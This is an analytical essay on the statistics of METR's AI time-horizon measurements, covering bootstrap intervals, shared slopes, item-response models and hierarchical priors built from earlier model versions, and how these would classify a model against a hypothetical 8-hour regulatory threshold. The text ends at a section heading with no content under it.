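# Using earlier models' results to narrow an AI system's time-horizon interval

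## What does a time-horizon measurement say, and how uncertain is it?

A time horizon measures how long a task an AI model can complete on its own, in human working time. A model with a time horizon of two hours has a predicted 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. Analysts sometimes use other probabilities, most often 80%, but "time horizon" without a stated probability means the 50% version. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025 and publishes estimates for leading models.

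A law that restricts highly autonomous AI has to say which models it covers. It could set a limit in hours, the time horizon at which a model moves into a stricter class, and that number would be easy to write into a statute. But measurement error can leave a model's class unclear. Suppose the limit is 8 hours and a new model measures 6 hours, with a 95% interval from 3 to 12. Its predecessor measured 2 hours seven months earlier. The new model's interval includes the limit, so the test alone does not settle its class. The regulator could pay for more testing. It could also let results from other models affect the estimate, which statisticians call borrowing. The evidence might come from earlier versions, the trend among leading models or the amount of computation used in training.

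So far the problem is hypothetical, because no enacted law or formal proposal appears to set a limit in hours. The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The AI developer Anthropic has proposed a bill based on the scale of possible harm, with a trigger of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The closest existing parallels to a limit in hours are voluntary. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, notes that many developers have committed to choosing safeguards according to measured capabilities.

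### From test runs to hours

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take humans from about a second to 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics processors. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks. METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length, because it is affected less by a single very slow attempt than the ordinary mean is. For 21 tasks without usable human times, researchers estimated the length.

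The AI model then attempted each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands on a computer. METR scored each run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, METR set the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.

The third step is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve along which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

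Here *t* is the human time for the task, and the fit estimates *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly the probability of success falls around that point. METR fits both numbers separately for each AI model, though some later analyses share the slope across models. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that no one family dominates the fit.

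The interval comes from a bootstrap, which simulates collecting new data by resampling the existing data. A computer draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve to this sample and records the new horizon. The computer repeats this process thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the published interval. Most of the interval's width comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite.

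Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let *p(t)* be a model's average success rate on tasks of length *t* from some distribution of tasks. They define the horizon at probability *q* as the length at which *p(t)* equals *q*. A horizon therefore depends on both the model and the distribution of tasks, so a statute that named a number of hours without naming the tasks would leave the limit undefined. In a list of common misreadings, METR noted that its original method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Task length is the time a person needs, and models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster, so the horizon is not the time for which an AI system can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares that person to a new hire or freelance contractor, someone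 competent who does not know the project.

### Published intervals and the end of the task suite

Errors in time horizons are multiplicative, so it is convenient to count them in doublings, which is the log2 scale. One doubling is a factor of two, two doublings are a factor of four, and the number of doublings between two horizons is the difference of their base-2 logarithms. The increase in task difficulty per doubling varies slightly. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI models between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a model needs little extra ability to double its horizon in that range. Outside it, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time.

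In December 2025 METR listed a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Early in 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and re-estimated 14 models. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and its interval shrank by more than half. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and was again hard to measure with the suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

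| Model | Tasks in suite | Estimate | 95% interval | Doublings below estimate | Doublings above estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 228 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| o3 | 228 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 228 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 1.4 | 2.1 |
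| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 1.2 | 2.5 |

(The Opus 4.6 figures follow a correction of March 2026 that lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20%. The other rows predate it.)

The second Opus 4.5 row is close to the invented case, with an estimate somewhat under 8 hours and an interval that extends to about 12 hours. If an 8-hour limit had been in force at the time, it would have raised the same problem.

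The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because the suite has too few hard tasks. To locate the point where success crosses 50%, the fit needs shorter tasks that the model mostly passes and longer ones that it mostly fails. Cotra counted 19 tasks above eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Some bootstrap samples omit most of the few tasks that the model fails, and in those samples the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the longest task in the suite. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so an upper end of 66 hours is extrapolated from the shape of the curve. The lower end varies much less because the tasks that the model solved constrain it.

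Even without that problem, there are too few long tasks to make fine distinctions. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the new model in the invented case has an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as its 6-hour horizon, the logistic curve gives it a 44% success rate on eight-hour tasks, compared with 50% for a model exactly at the limit. Repeating the runs does little to distinguish the two, because a given model always succeeds or always fails on many tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If all tasks behaved that way, a success rate from 31 independent tasks would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, more than the 6-point gap that decides the classification. The real fit also uses shorter tasks, but these help only to the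 extent that the assumed curve is right.

Adding more long tasks would directly reduce the uncertainty, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human timings for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

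### Errors outside the interval

The bootstrap treats the human times and the shape of the curve as fixed. In March 2026 METR tested how much those choices matter. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes with all 228 tasks, and 7 hours 11 minutes without the 34 tasks whose text is public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Under an 8-hour limit, the model's classification would have depended on whether those tasks counted. Better results on easy tasks can also lower the estimated horizon. When METR replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a model that never fails easy tasks gets a steeper curve.

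Human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Its rough correction for this noise would lower the Opus 4.6 estimate by 25 to 40%, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, instead raises horizons by 28 to 47%. In the same analysis, uncertainty about human times widened the intervals by 14%, and a systematic timing error as large as the typical spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

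METR judges that reasonable alternatives mostly give estimates inside the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks remains the largest source of error. That seems fair for most models. But when a legal limit also falls inside the interval, a reasonable alternative could move the estimate across the limit. A regulator would have to fix the task list, the timing rules and the curve in advance, or the class of a borderline model could depend on choices that an analyst made after seeing the results.

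By May 2026 METR was marking all measurements above 16 hours on its existing suite as unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported results on new, harder tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some of these are far longer than the old tasks and some call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Adding longer tasks raises the longest time horizon the suite can measure, but models keep reaching the new limit. Using its early 2026 suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, for models released since 2023, compared with roughly seven months for 2019 to 2025 in the original paper.

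### From an interval to a probability

On the log2 scale, the invented measurement's interval of 3 to 12 hours extends one doubling either side of the 6-hour estimate. If errors on this scale follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, so the standard deviation is 1/1.96, or 0.51 doublings. The 8-hour limit is 0.415 doublings above the estimate.

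METR reports 95% confidence intervals. When a sound method is used many times, 95% of the intervals it produces contain the true value. This percentage is called the method's coverage. It is not the probability that this particular model's time horizon is between 3 and 12 hours, or that it exceeds 8 hours.

To get such a probability, an analyst needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for the model's horizon, fixed before using the model's own test results. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior at each possible horizon by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results if that horizon were the true one. Rescaling the products so that the probabilities add up to one gives the posterior. A range that holds 95% of the posterior is a 95% credible interval. It answers the regulator's question directly, but it is only as reliable as its assumptions. *(Updated) METR’s data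 can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's data, reports that its own credible intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats human times as known.

Suppose first that the prior is flat on the log2 scale, so every doubling is equally probable beforehand. The posterior is then a normal curve centred on 6 hours with a standard deviation of 0.51 doublings, and the credible interval is again 3 to 12 hours. About 21% of the posterior lies at or above 8 hours. A regulator who placed the model in the laxer class would run about a one-in-five risk of false clearance, meaning classifying a model as below the limit when its true horizon is at or above it.

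The standard deviation would have to fall from 0.51 to 0.21 doublings for the whole interval to end below 8 hours with the estimate still at 6 hours. With independent tasks, that would take nearly six times as much test evidence. The flat prior is also a strange starting point, because it treats a horizon of six seconds as being as plausible as one of six hours, even though the model's predecessor had already been measured at two hours.

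The bell curve is also a simplification, and for capable models it favors clearance by understating the chance that the model is at or above the limit. Real intervals near the end of a task suite are lopsided. The one for Opus 4.6 extends 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above. Suppose the invented interval instead ran from 3 to 24 hours, with half the probability on each side of 6 hours and a normal shape within each half. The chance that the model is at or above the limit would be about 34%.

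## What do earlier models' test results reveal about a new model?

Results from earlier models can affect the estimate of a new model's time horizon in two ways. An analyst can use them to learn about the test, specifically how hard each task is for AI models and how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The analyst can also use them to form a prior for the new model's ability, for example that the successor to a model with a two-hour horizon probably has a horizon of a few hours.

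The difference matters in a legal setting. If earlier models' results are used only to determine the properties of the test, the new model's class still depends on its own results. Two models with the same results on the same tasks get the same horizon, regardless of who built them or when they were released. Using earlier results to form an expectation about the new model's ability removes that guarantee, since a model could then be placed in the laxer class partly because its predecessor was weak.

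For its headline figures, METR fits the curve and runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so GPT-5's results don't affect the figure for Opus 4.6. A regulator can therefore treat the two figures as separate pieces of evidence, although they come from the same tasks. Figures from a pooled fit need more care, because a regulator who combined one with a prior built from earlier versions could count the same results twice. Any figure based on the "MCI" method in the appendices to Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update should also be checked for double counting.

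### A common slope

The slope of the success curve is the simplest result to borrow from earlier models. Suppose the new model in the invented case solves 72% of two-hour tasks. If the slope *β* is 0.6 per doubling, the odds of failure rise by a factor of 1.8 each time task length doubles, and the curve reaches 50% at 6 hours. With the same 72%, a shallower slope of 0.45 implies a horizon of 8.7 hours, and a steeper slope of 0.8 implies 4.6 hours. The suite has too few long tasks to settle which slope is right, but an analyst who knows the slope from other models can estimate the horizon more precisely from the tasks available.

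METR has had to borrow the slope before, because many public benchmarks report only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both a horizon and a slope. For those benchmarks, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assumed a slope of about 0.6, the average on METR's own suite.

The evidence that borrowing improves predictions came out of a mistake. Until March 2026, METR's software included a penalty that pulled every model's slope towards zero. This made the curves too shallow and inflated the horizons of the strongest models. Alexander Barry, in a research note for METR that month, saw no good reason to pull slopes towards zero but thought it could make sense to pull them towards their average. A penalty of that sort changes the quantity that the fit maximises to

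$$\text{log-likelihood} - \lambda\sum_j(\beta_j-\bar\beta)^2,$$

where *β<sub>j</sub>* is the slope of AI model *j*, *β̄* is the average slope and *λ* sets the strength of the pull. When *λ* is zero, every model keeps its own slope. As *λ* grows, the slopes converge on a single value.

Barry compared the options by cross-validation. For each pairing of an AI model with a task family, Barry removed the model's attempts at that family, refitted the curve and predicted the missing results. Leaving out whole families prevented results on near-duplicate tasks from revealing the missing ones. Predictions kept improving as the pull toward a shared slope got stronger, so Barry took the limiting case of one slope for all models. This curve predicted the held-out results better than every other curve in the comparison, by both squared error and likelihood. A separate slope for each model can in principle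 fit better, but the estimates from the available data are so imprecise that the extra noise outweighs the benefit.

The choice of curve makes only a modest difference for most models but a large one for Opus 4.6. Its horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes with its own slope and about 8 hours 20 minutes with the common slope (calculated back from Barry's noise-corrected figure). The difference is half a doubling, about as large as the standard deviation of the invented measurement, and under an 8-hour limit it would turn a fairly clear case into a borderline one. The common slope also made the estimate less sensitive to noise in the human times. Barry's correction for that noise lowered the estimate by 6% with the common slope and by 36% with the model's own slope.

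A common slope has another advantage for a legal test. With separate slopes, fewer failures on easy tasks can shorten a model's horizon, as METR's test on Opus 4.6 showed. If the regulator fixes the slope before testing, every additional success raises the estimate, so a developer cannot move a model into the laxer class by improving it.

If the success rate of the newest model, Opus 4.6, falls more slowly with task length than other models' rates do, the common slope puts its horizon too low, which makes false clearance more likely. Barry's cross-validation cannot rule this out because it held out task families but kept each AI model's other results in the fit. It therefore supports using a common slope to predict how a model already in the data will do on unfamiliar tasks. A regulator would want a further test that estimates the slope only from models released before some date and checks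 its predictions for the next release.

### Learning how hard the tasks are

Nguyen and Fithian took the common slope as their baseline and asked what else AI models could share. Their data cover 26 AI models and 228 tasks in 79 families. In the baseline, the log-odds that model *j* succeeds on a task of human length *t* are

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta\log_2 t .$$

Each model has its own ability *α<sub>j</sub>*, and all models share the slope *β*. The curve crosses 50% where the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power *α<sub>j</sub>*/*β*.

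This formula assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed that assumption by replacing log<sub>2</sub> *t* with *f*(log<sub>2</sub> *t*), where *f* is a spline, a smooth curve built from joined polynomial pieces. Its slope can vary, but the curve can never fall. METR had tried fitting a separate spline to each model and found no improvement on the baseline. Nguyen and Fithian think fitting them separately was probably why. One model's results are too sparse to determine a flexible curve, but the combined results of 26 models are enough to fit one.

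Their other proposal comes from item-response theory, the branch of statistics that test designers use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Here the AI models take the place of the students. Task *i* has a difficulty *θ<sub>i</sub>*, which its human time *T<sub>i</sub>* predicts only in part:

$$\log\frac{\tilde p_{ij}}{1-\tilde p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - \beta\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i .$$

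The term *ξ* is a shift in difficulty shared by all the tasks in a family, and *ε* is a shift specific to one task. Both follow normal distributions with mean zero, and their spread can vary with task length. If many AI models fail a task but pass others of the same length, the fit gives that task a high *θ<sub>i</sub>*. The estimate of each task's difficulty combines the results of every model that attempted it with the difficulty typical of its length. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* used the same family of methods and also found that tasks of equal length vary a lot in difficulty.

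Nguyen and Fithian calculate the time horizon by averaging the success probability over the difficulties that a new task of length *t* from a new family might have. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, this average is 50% exactly where *f*(log<sub>2</sub> *t*) equals *α<sub>j</sub>*/*β*. The spread in difficulty therefore does not directly affect the 50% horizon, though it does affect the 80% horizon.

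| Fit | Estimated separately for each AI model | Shared by all AI models |
|---|---|---|
| METR's headline fit | ability, slope | nothing |
| Baseline | ability | slope |
| Shared spline | ability | slope, curve from human time to difficulty |
| Item-response fit | ability | slope, curve, difficulty of each task, correlation between repeated runs |

These fits include no expectation about the new model's ability. Each model's ability, *α<sub>j</sub>*, is a free parameter that the equations don't tie to the abilities of earlier versions. Nguyen and Fithian use release dates only to plot the results, so the exponential growth in their chart is a finding, and the method would also have shown a slowdown if there had been one.

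Nguyen and Fithian compared the fits by cross-validation, dividing the task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. Two of their four scores, the log score and the Brier score, measure the accuracy of predicted probabilities across all tasks. The other two measure how well each fit places the 50% and 80% horizons. The score for the 50% horizon adds a penalty for every failure on a task shorter than the estimated horizon and every success on a longer one. They calculated each score under three task weightings, for 12 comparisons in total.

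The shared spline and the item-response fit both beat the baseline on all 12 scores. The baseline beat METR's headline fit on 11 of them, losing only on the score for the 50% horizon with every task weighted equally. That score is one of the most relevant to a limit in hours, so the case for a common slope is a little weaker for classifying models than for predicting their results in general.

Most of the improvement over the baseline came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The flat region of difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, which the baseline has to fit with a straight line, affects these models most. Some of their corrected horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, all three curves nearly coincide, so a regulator with an 8-hour limit would gain little from the spline today.

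The flat region matters more when a regulator compares a model with its earlier versions. According to Nguyen and Fithian, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A developer whose early versions crossed the flat region would therefore seem to have progressed faster than it had. In the invented case, both horizons (2 hours and 6 hours) lie above the region, so comparing them is more reliable. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond the 30 hours that existing tasks cover.

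*BRIDGE* (2026) applies an item-response method to several benchmarks together and finds a simpler relationship, in which difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Both results can hold, since a line may fit the whole range well and still miss a local bend. *BRIDGE* also infers human times for new benchmarks from AI performance alone, which would make long tasks less expensive to label. But a task's length in "hours" would then depend partly on earlier models' failures, so a limit in hours would be partly relative to those models.

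Analysts also learn less about hard tasks than about easy ones from earlier models' results. With a 2-hour time horizon and a slope of 0.6, the predecessor in the invented case would solve about 23% of eight-hour tasks and 14% of sixteen-hour tasks. When a model fails a task every time, an analyst learns that the task is hard for that model but not how hard. A weaker predecessor therefore provides the least information about the tasks that matter most for an 8-hour limit.

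A single difficulty number can also mislead. In one of METR's comparisons, Opus 4.5 failed a machine-learning research task on every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed it on every attempt. On a public task in symbolic regression, which asks for a formula that fits some data, the success rate rose from 0% to 83%. Opus 4.6 seems especially good at tasks that require optimising a measurable result. An item-response fit based on earlier models would have rated such tasks as hard for every model. It would then have counted Opus 4.6's successes on them as evidence of greater general ability, when they were partly due to a particular strength.

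### Why repeated runs agree so often

Each AI model attempts the same task several times, and the attempts usually all succeed or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened in 83% of these sets of runs, compared with the about 60% expected if every attempt were independent and had the success probability that the baseline gives for a task of that length.

The 60% figure is already high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for the model attempting them, so all attempts are expected to have the same result. The discrepancy is clearest on tasks near the model's time horizon, where its chance of success is about 50%. Six independent attempts at such a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time, but in METR's data GPT-5's attempts all had the same result on about two-thirds of these tasks.

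The reason is that human time leaves out much of what determines success. Some two-hour tasks are easy for AI models in general and some are hard, and repeating an attempt does not change which sort of task it is. The difficulty *θ<sub>i</sub>* accounts for this part. There is also the match between one model and one task. A model may happen to know the software library that a task needs, or it may misread the instructions in the same way every time. Nguyen and Fithian account for that by letting the success probability of each pairing vary around the value that ability and difficulty predict:

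$$p_{ij}\sim\text{Beta}\big(\tilde p_{ij}\varphi,\ (1-\tilde p_{ij})\varphi\big), \qquad \varphi=\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

The beta distribution covers values between zero and one. *ρ* is the correlation between two runs of the same model on the same task once difficulty is known. When *ρ* is close to zero, every pairing has nearly the predicted probability. When it is close to one, most pairings have a probability near zero or one, so repeated runs almost always agree.

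Correlation between repeated runs limits how much evidence they provide. For a given pairing, *n* runs with correlation *ρ* carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent runs. If *ρ* were 0.5, eight runs would carry as much information as 1.8 independent runs, and no number of repeats could carry more than two independent runs would. An analysis that counted all eight as independent would give too narrow an interval. METR's bootstrap largely avoids this mistake because it resamples whole families and tasks as well as runs. A regulator who replaced it with a simple pooled regression and used the regression's standard errors unadjusted would get an unjustifiably narrower interval.

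### Errors that every version shares

Pooling results from many AI models does not add tasks to the suite. Suppose the suite has *K* tasks of about eight hours, and the difficulty of such tasks varies with a standard deviation of *s*. Even if analysts knew the difficulty of all *K* tasks perfectly, the average difficulty of those tasks would estimate the average for eight-hour tasks in general with a standard error of *s*/√*K*. Only adding tasks can reduce this error, no matter how many models' results are pooled.

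All versions of a model also face the same tasks, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. If a suite's long tasks happen to be easy for their length, every capable version gets too long a horizon. When *n* measurements each have a standard deviation of *s* and any two of their errors have a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation of the average is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}} .$$

Suppose five versions have the same true horizon, and each estimate has the invented measurement's standard deviation of 0.51 doublings. If their errors were independent, averaging would cut the standard deviation by 55%, to 0.23 doublings, and an interval of 3 to 12 hours around an estimate of 6 would shrink to 4.4 to 8.2 hours. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging would cut the standard deviation by only 8%, to 0.47 doublings, and the interval would be 3.2 to 11.3 hours. At that correlation,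 averaging any number of versions would cut the standard deviation by at most 11%. A regulator who wrongly assumed independence would come close to clearing the model, even though the evidence had barely improved.

The true correlation is uncertain, and 0.8 is only an illustration. In discussing the method's limitations, METR (2026) says the error bars for comparing two models are "a bit smaller" because the models' performance is correlated. If that means a bit smaller than the error bars for a single model, the correlation is slightly above 0.5, and averaging five versions would cut the standard deviation by about a fifth. That correlation would cover only the errors that the bootstrap captures. An error in the human times affects every version that depends on those tasks, so errors of this kind are probably more correlated.

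The correlation also depends on how close two models are in ability. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite early in the year, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for five models from 2025 rose by 7% to 55%. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Estimates for models of similar ability depend on the same part of the suite, so a change there moves them together, while a much weaker model's estimate depends on other tasks. For a regulator, the versions most like the new model are the most relevant, but their estimates are also the most likely to share the errors in the new model's estimate.

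Errors in the human times are the clearest example of errors that pooling cannot reduce. The systematic timing error in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. If the recorded times in the invented case were too short by that factor, the true horizons would be 13.8 hours for the new model and 4.6 hours for its predecessor. If they were too long, the horizons would be 2.6 and 0.9 hours. The new model would be above the limit in the first case and below it in the second, and testing ten more versions on the same tasks would not show which was right.

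In both cases, though, the new model's horizon is three times its predecessor's. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between them, so it doesn't change the growth rate. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR also notes that its longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, so even a timing error that grew with task length would have little effect on the long-run trend.

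Errors from the choice of tasks also partly cancel when two models are compared. If the predecessor's measurement were as uncertain as the new model's, the 95% interval for the ratio of 3 would run from 1.1 to 8.0 with independent errors, and from 1.9 to 4.6 with a correlation of 0.8. Earlier versions' results are therefore quite good for measuring how much the new model has improved, even though the same correlation makes them nearly useless for judging whether its horizon is above or below 8 hours. Evaluators could apply this information directly to a rule that took effect when a model's horizon had doubled since the last full assessment, but to apply it to a fixed limit in hours they would need other evidence of the predecessor's horizon.

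Growth rates are less reliable over short periods and near the top of the range. When METR changed its task suite, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that a systematic error in the estimated human times for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a related problem that can't be checked with the public data. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easy ones. The horizons estimated for recent models would then be too low, and so would the growth rate that a regulator might use to predict the next model's horizon.

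## How does a prior built from earlier versions narrow the interval?

A regulator who can roughly predict a successor's capability can combine that prediction with the test result. One way is to use a hierarchical prior, which treats related versions as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's centre and spread from them.

The analyst predicts each version's horizon from expected growth and treats the deviations from those predictions as the draws. The horizons themselves are unsuitable as draws because successive versions improve. If three earlier versions had horizons of 30 minutes, 1 hour and 2 hours, a distribution fitted to them would centre on 1 hour and pull every new model's estimate towards it. The between-version spread is the standard deviation, in doublings, of the true horizons around their predicted values.

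In the invented case the prediction is 4 hours, one doubling above the predecessor, on the assumption that horizons double every seven months.

### Combining the prior with the test result

Let *θ* be the base-2 logarithm of the new model's true horizon in hours, and *y* the logarithm of its measured horizon. The model has two parts:

$$y \mid \theta \sim N(\theta, s^2), \qquad \theta \sim N(\mu, \tau^2).$$

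Here *s* is the standard deviation of the measurement error, *μ* is the predicted value and *τ* is the between-version spread. Bayes' rule multiplies the two normal densities, which adds their exponents:

$$-\tfrac12\left[\frac{(\theta-y)^2}{s^2}+\frac{(\theta-\mu)^2}{\tau^2}\right].$$

This is a quadratic in *θ*, so the posterior is also normal. Completing the square gives its mean *m* and variance *v*:

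$$m=\frac{y/s^2+\mu/\tau^2}{1/s^2+1/\tau^2}, \qquad v=\frac{1}{1/s^2+1/\tau^2}.$$

The reciprocal of a variance is called a precision. The posterior mean is the average of the test result and the prediction, each weighted by its precision, and the posterior precision is the sum of the two. An equivalent form is easier to interpret:

$$m=\mu+w(y-\mu), \qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}, \qquad \sqrt v = s\sqrt w .$$

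The final estimate starts at the prediction and moves toward the measurement by a share of the gap between them, given by the weight *w*. Statisticians call leaving out the rest of the gap shrinkage.

If the spread is zero, *w* is zero and the estimate equals the prediction, whatever the model's test results. This is called complete pooling. As the spread grows without limit, *w* approaches one and the estimate comes to depend only on the model's own results. TensorFlow's software tutorial *Eight Schools* calls this the no-pooling model.

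In the invented case, the test result *y* is log<sub>2</sub> 6 = 2.58, its standard error *s* is 0.51 doublings, and the prior mean *μ* is log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2. The test result has a precision of 3.84, and a prior with a spread of 0.5 doublings has a precision of 4. The weight on the test is therefore 0.49, and the posterior mean is 2.29, or 4.9 hours. The posterior standard deviation is 0.36 doublings, so the 95% interval runs from 3.0 to 7.9 hours.

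| Between-version spread (doublings) | Weight on the model's own test | Estimate | 95% interval | Probability of 8 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 h | none | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 4.3 h | 3.2 to 5.9 h | below 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 4.9 h | 3.0 to 7.9 h | 2% |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 5.3 h | 3.0 to 9.4 h | 8% |
| 1 | 0.79 | 5.5 h | 3.0 to 10.2 h | 12% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 5.9 h | 3.0 to 11.5 h | 18% |
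| no limit | 1 | 6 h | 3 to 12 h | 21% |

The test result and the predicted value are the same in every row, so whether the interval ends below the limit depends only on the spread. The interval ends about four minutes below the limit at a spread of 0.5 doublings, reaches it at 0.51, and extends more than two hours past it at 1 doubling. A regulator would therefore have to know the spread quite precisely to settle this case with the prior.

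Almost all the narrowing happens at the top of the interval. The prediction from earlier versions is below the measured value, so the prior lowers the estimate as well as shortening the interval. Both effects bring the upper end down, but they nearly cancel at the lower end. If the prediction were above the measured value, the narrowing would come mostly from raising the lower end.

The formula for the variance does not include the measured horizon *y*, so the interval would be just as narrow if the new model's measured horizon were 30 hours, even though that would be a strong sign that the prediction was wrong. Unlike some priors, the normal prior does not lose influence when it conflicts with the data.

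### Uncertainty about the predecessor

The table's 4-hour prediction is based on the predecessor's measured 2 hours, but the table doesn't account for the error in that measurement. If that error also has a standard deviation of 0.51 doublings and is independent of the new model's error, the prior's standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 0.71 doublings. The posterior estimate is then 5.2 hours, with an interval from 3.0 to 9.2 hours, and the model no longer clears the limit.

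Correlated errors reduce the prior's benefit further. With a correlation of 0.8, the posterior is 5.7 hours (2.9 to 11.2), hardly better than the test alone, because the prediction shares most of the test's error. The narrower interval of 3.0 to 7.9 hours therefore requires both a small spread and a much more precise estimate of the predecessor's horizon than METR's current suite allows.

### Why the spread is hard to estimate

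Suppose a developer has released five versions whose measured horizons deviate from the predicted ones with a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings. Some of that variation is measurement error, which has a standard deviation of 0.51 doublings. Subtracting the error variance leaves 0.7² − 0.51² = 0.23, so the true horizons deviate from the predicted ones with a standard deviation of about 0.48 doublings, which is just small enough to clear the new model.

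Five versions are far too few to support that conclusion. If the deviations are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the spread runs from zero to 1.9 doublings, which covers nearly every row of the table. Even if analysts could measure every horizon perfectly, they would need about 50 versions to know the spread to within 20%.

The analyst also assumed that the versions' errors were independent when subtracting the error variance. Shared errors cancel when versions are compared, so if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the analyst should subtract only a fifth of that variance. The estimated spread is then 0.66 doublings, and the new model does not pass.

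Real releases suggest that the steps between versions can be uneven. OpenAI's step from o3 to GPT-5 was 0.8 doublings in under four months, almost exactly what METR's doubling time of 131 days predicts. Anthropic's step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was about 1.2 doublings in two and a half months, twice the predicted amount. Measurement error could account for much of the difference. The step from o3 to GPT-5 was under 0.6 doublings on METR's original task suite, for which the forum user tdko gives horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes. An analyst who combined horizons from the two suites would mistake some of the effect of changing tasks for variation between versions.

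The record also has gaps. As of May 2026, METR had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat its list as complete. It prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of autonomy-related risk. If the models it evaluates for this reason tend to be those people expect to be unusually capable, the measured versions may poorly reflect how much ordinary releases vary.

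### Choosing a prior for the spread

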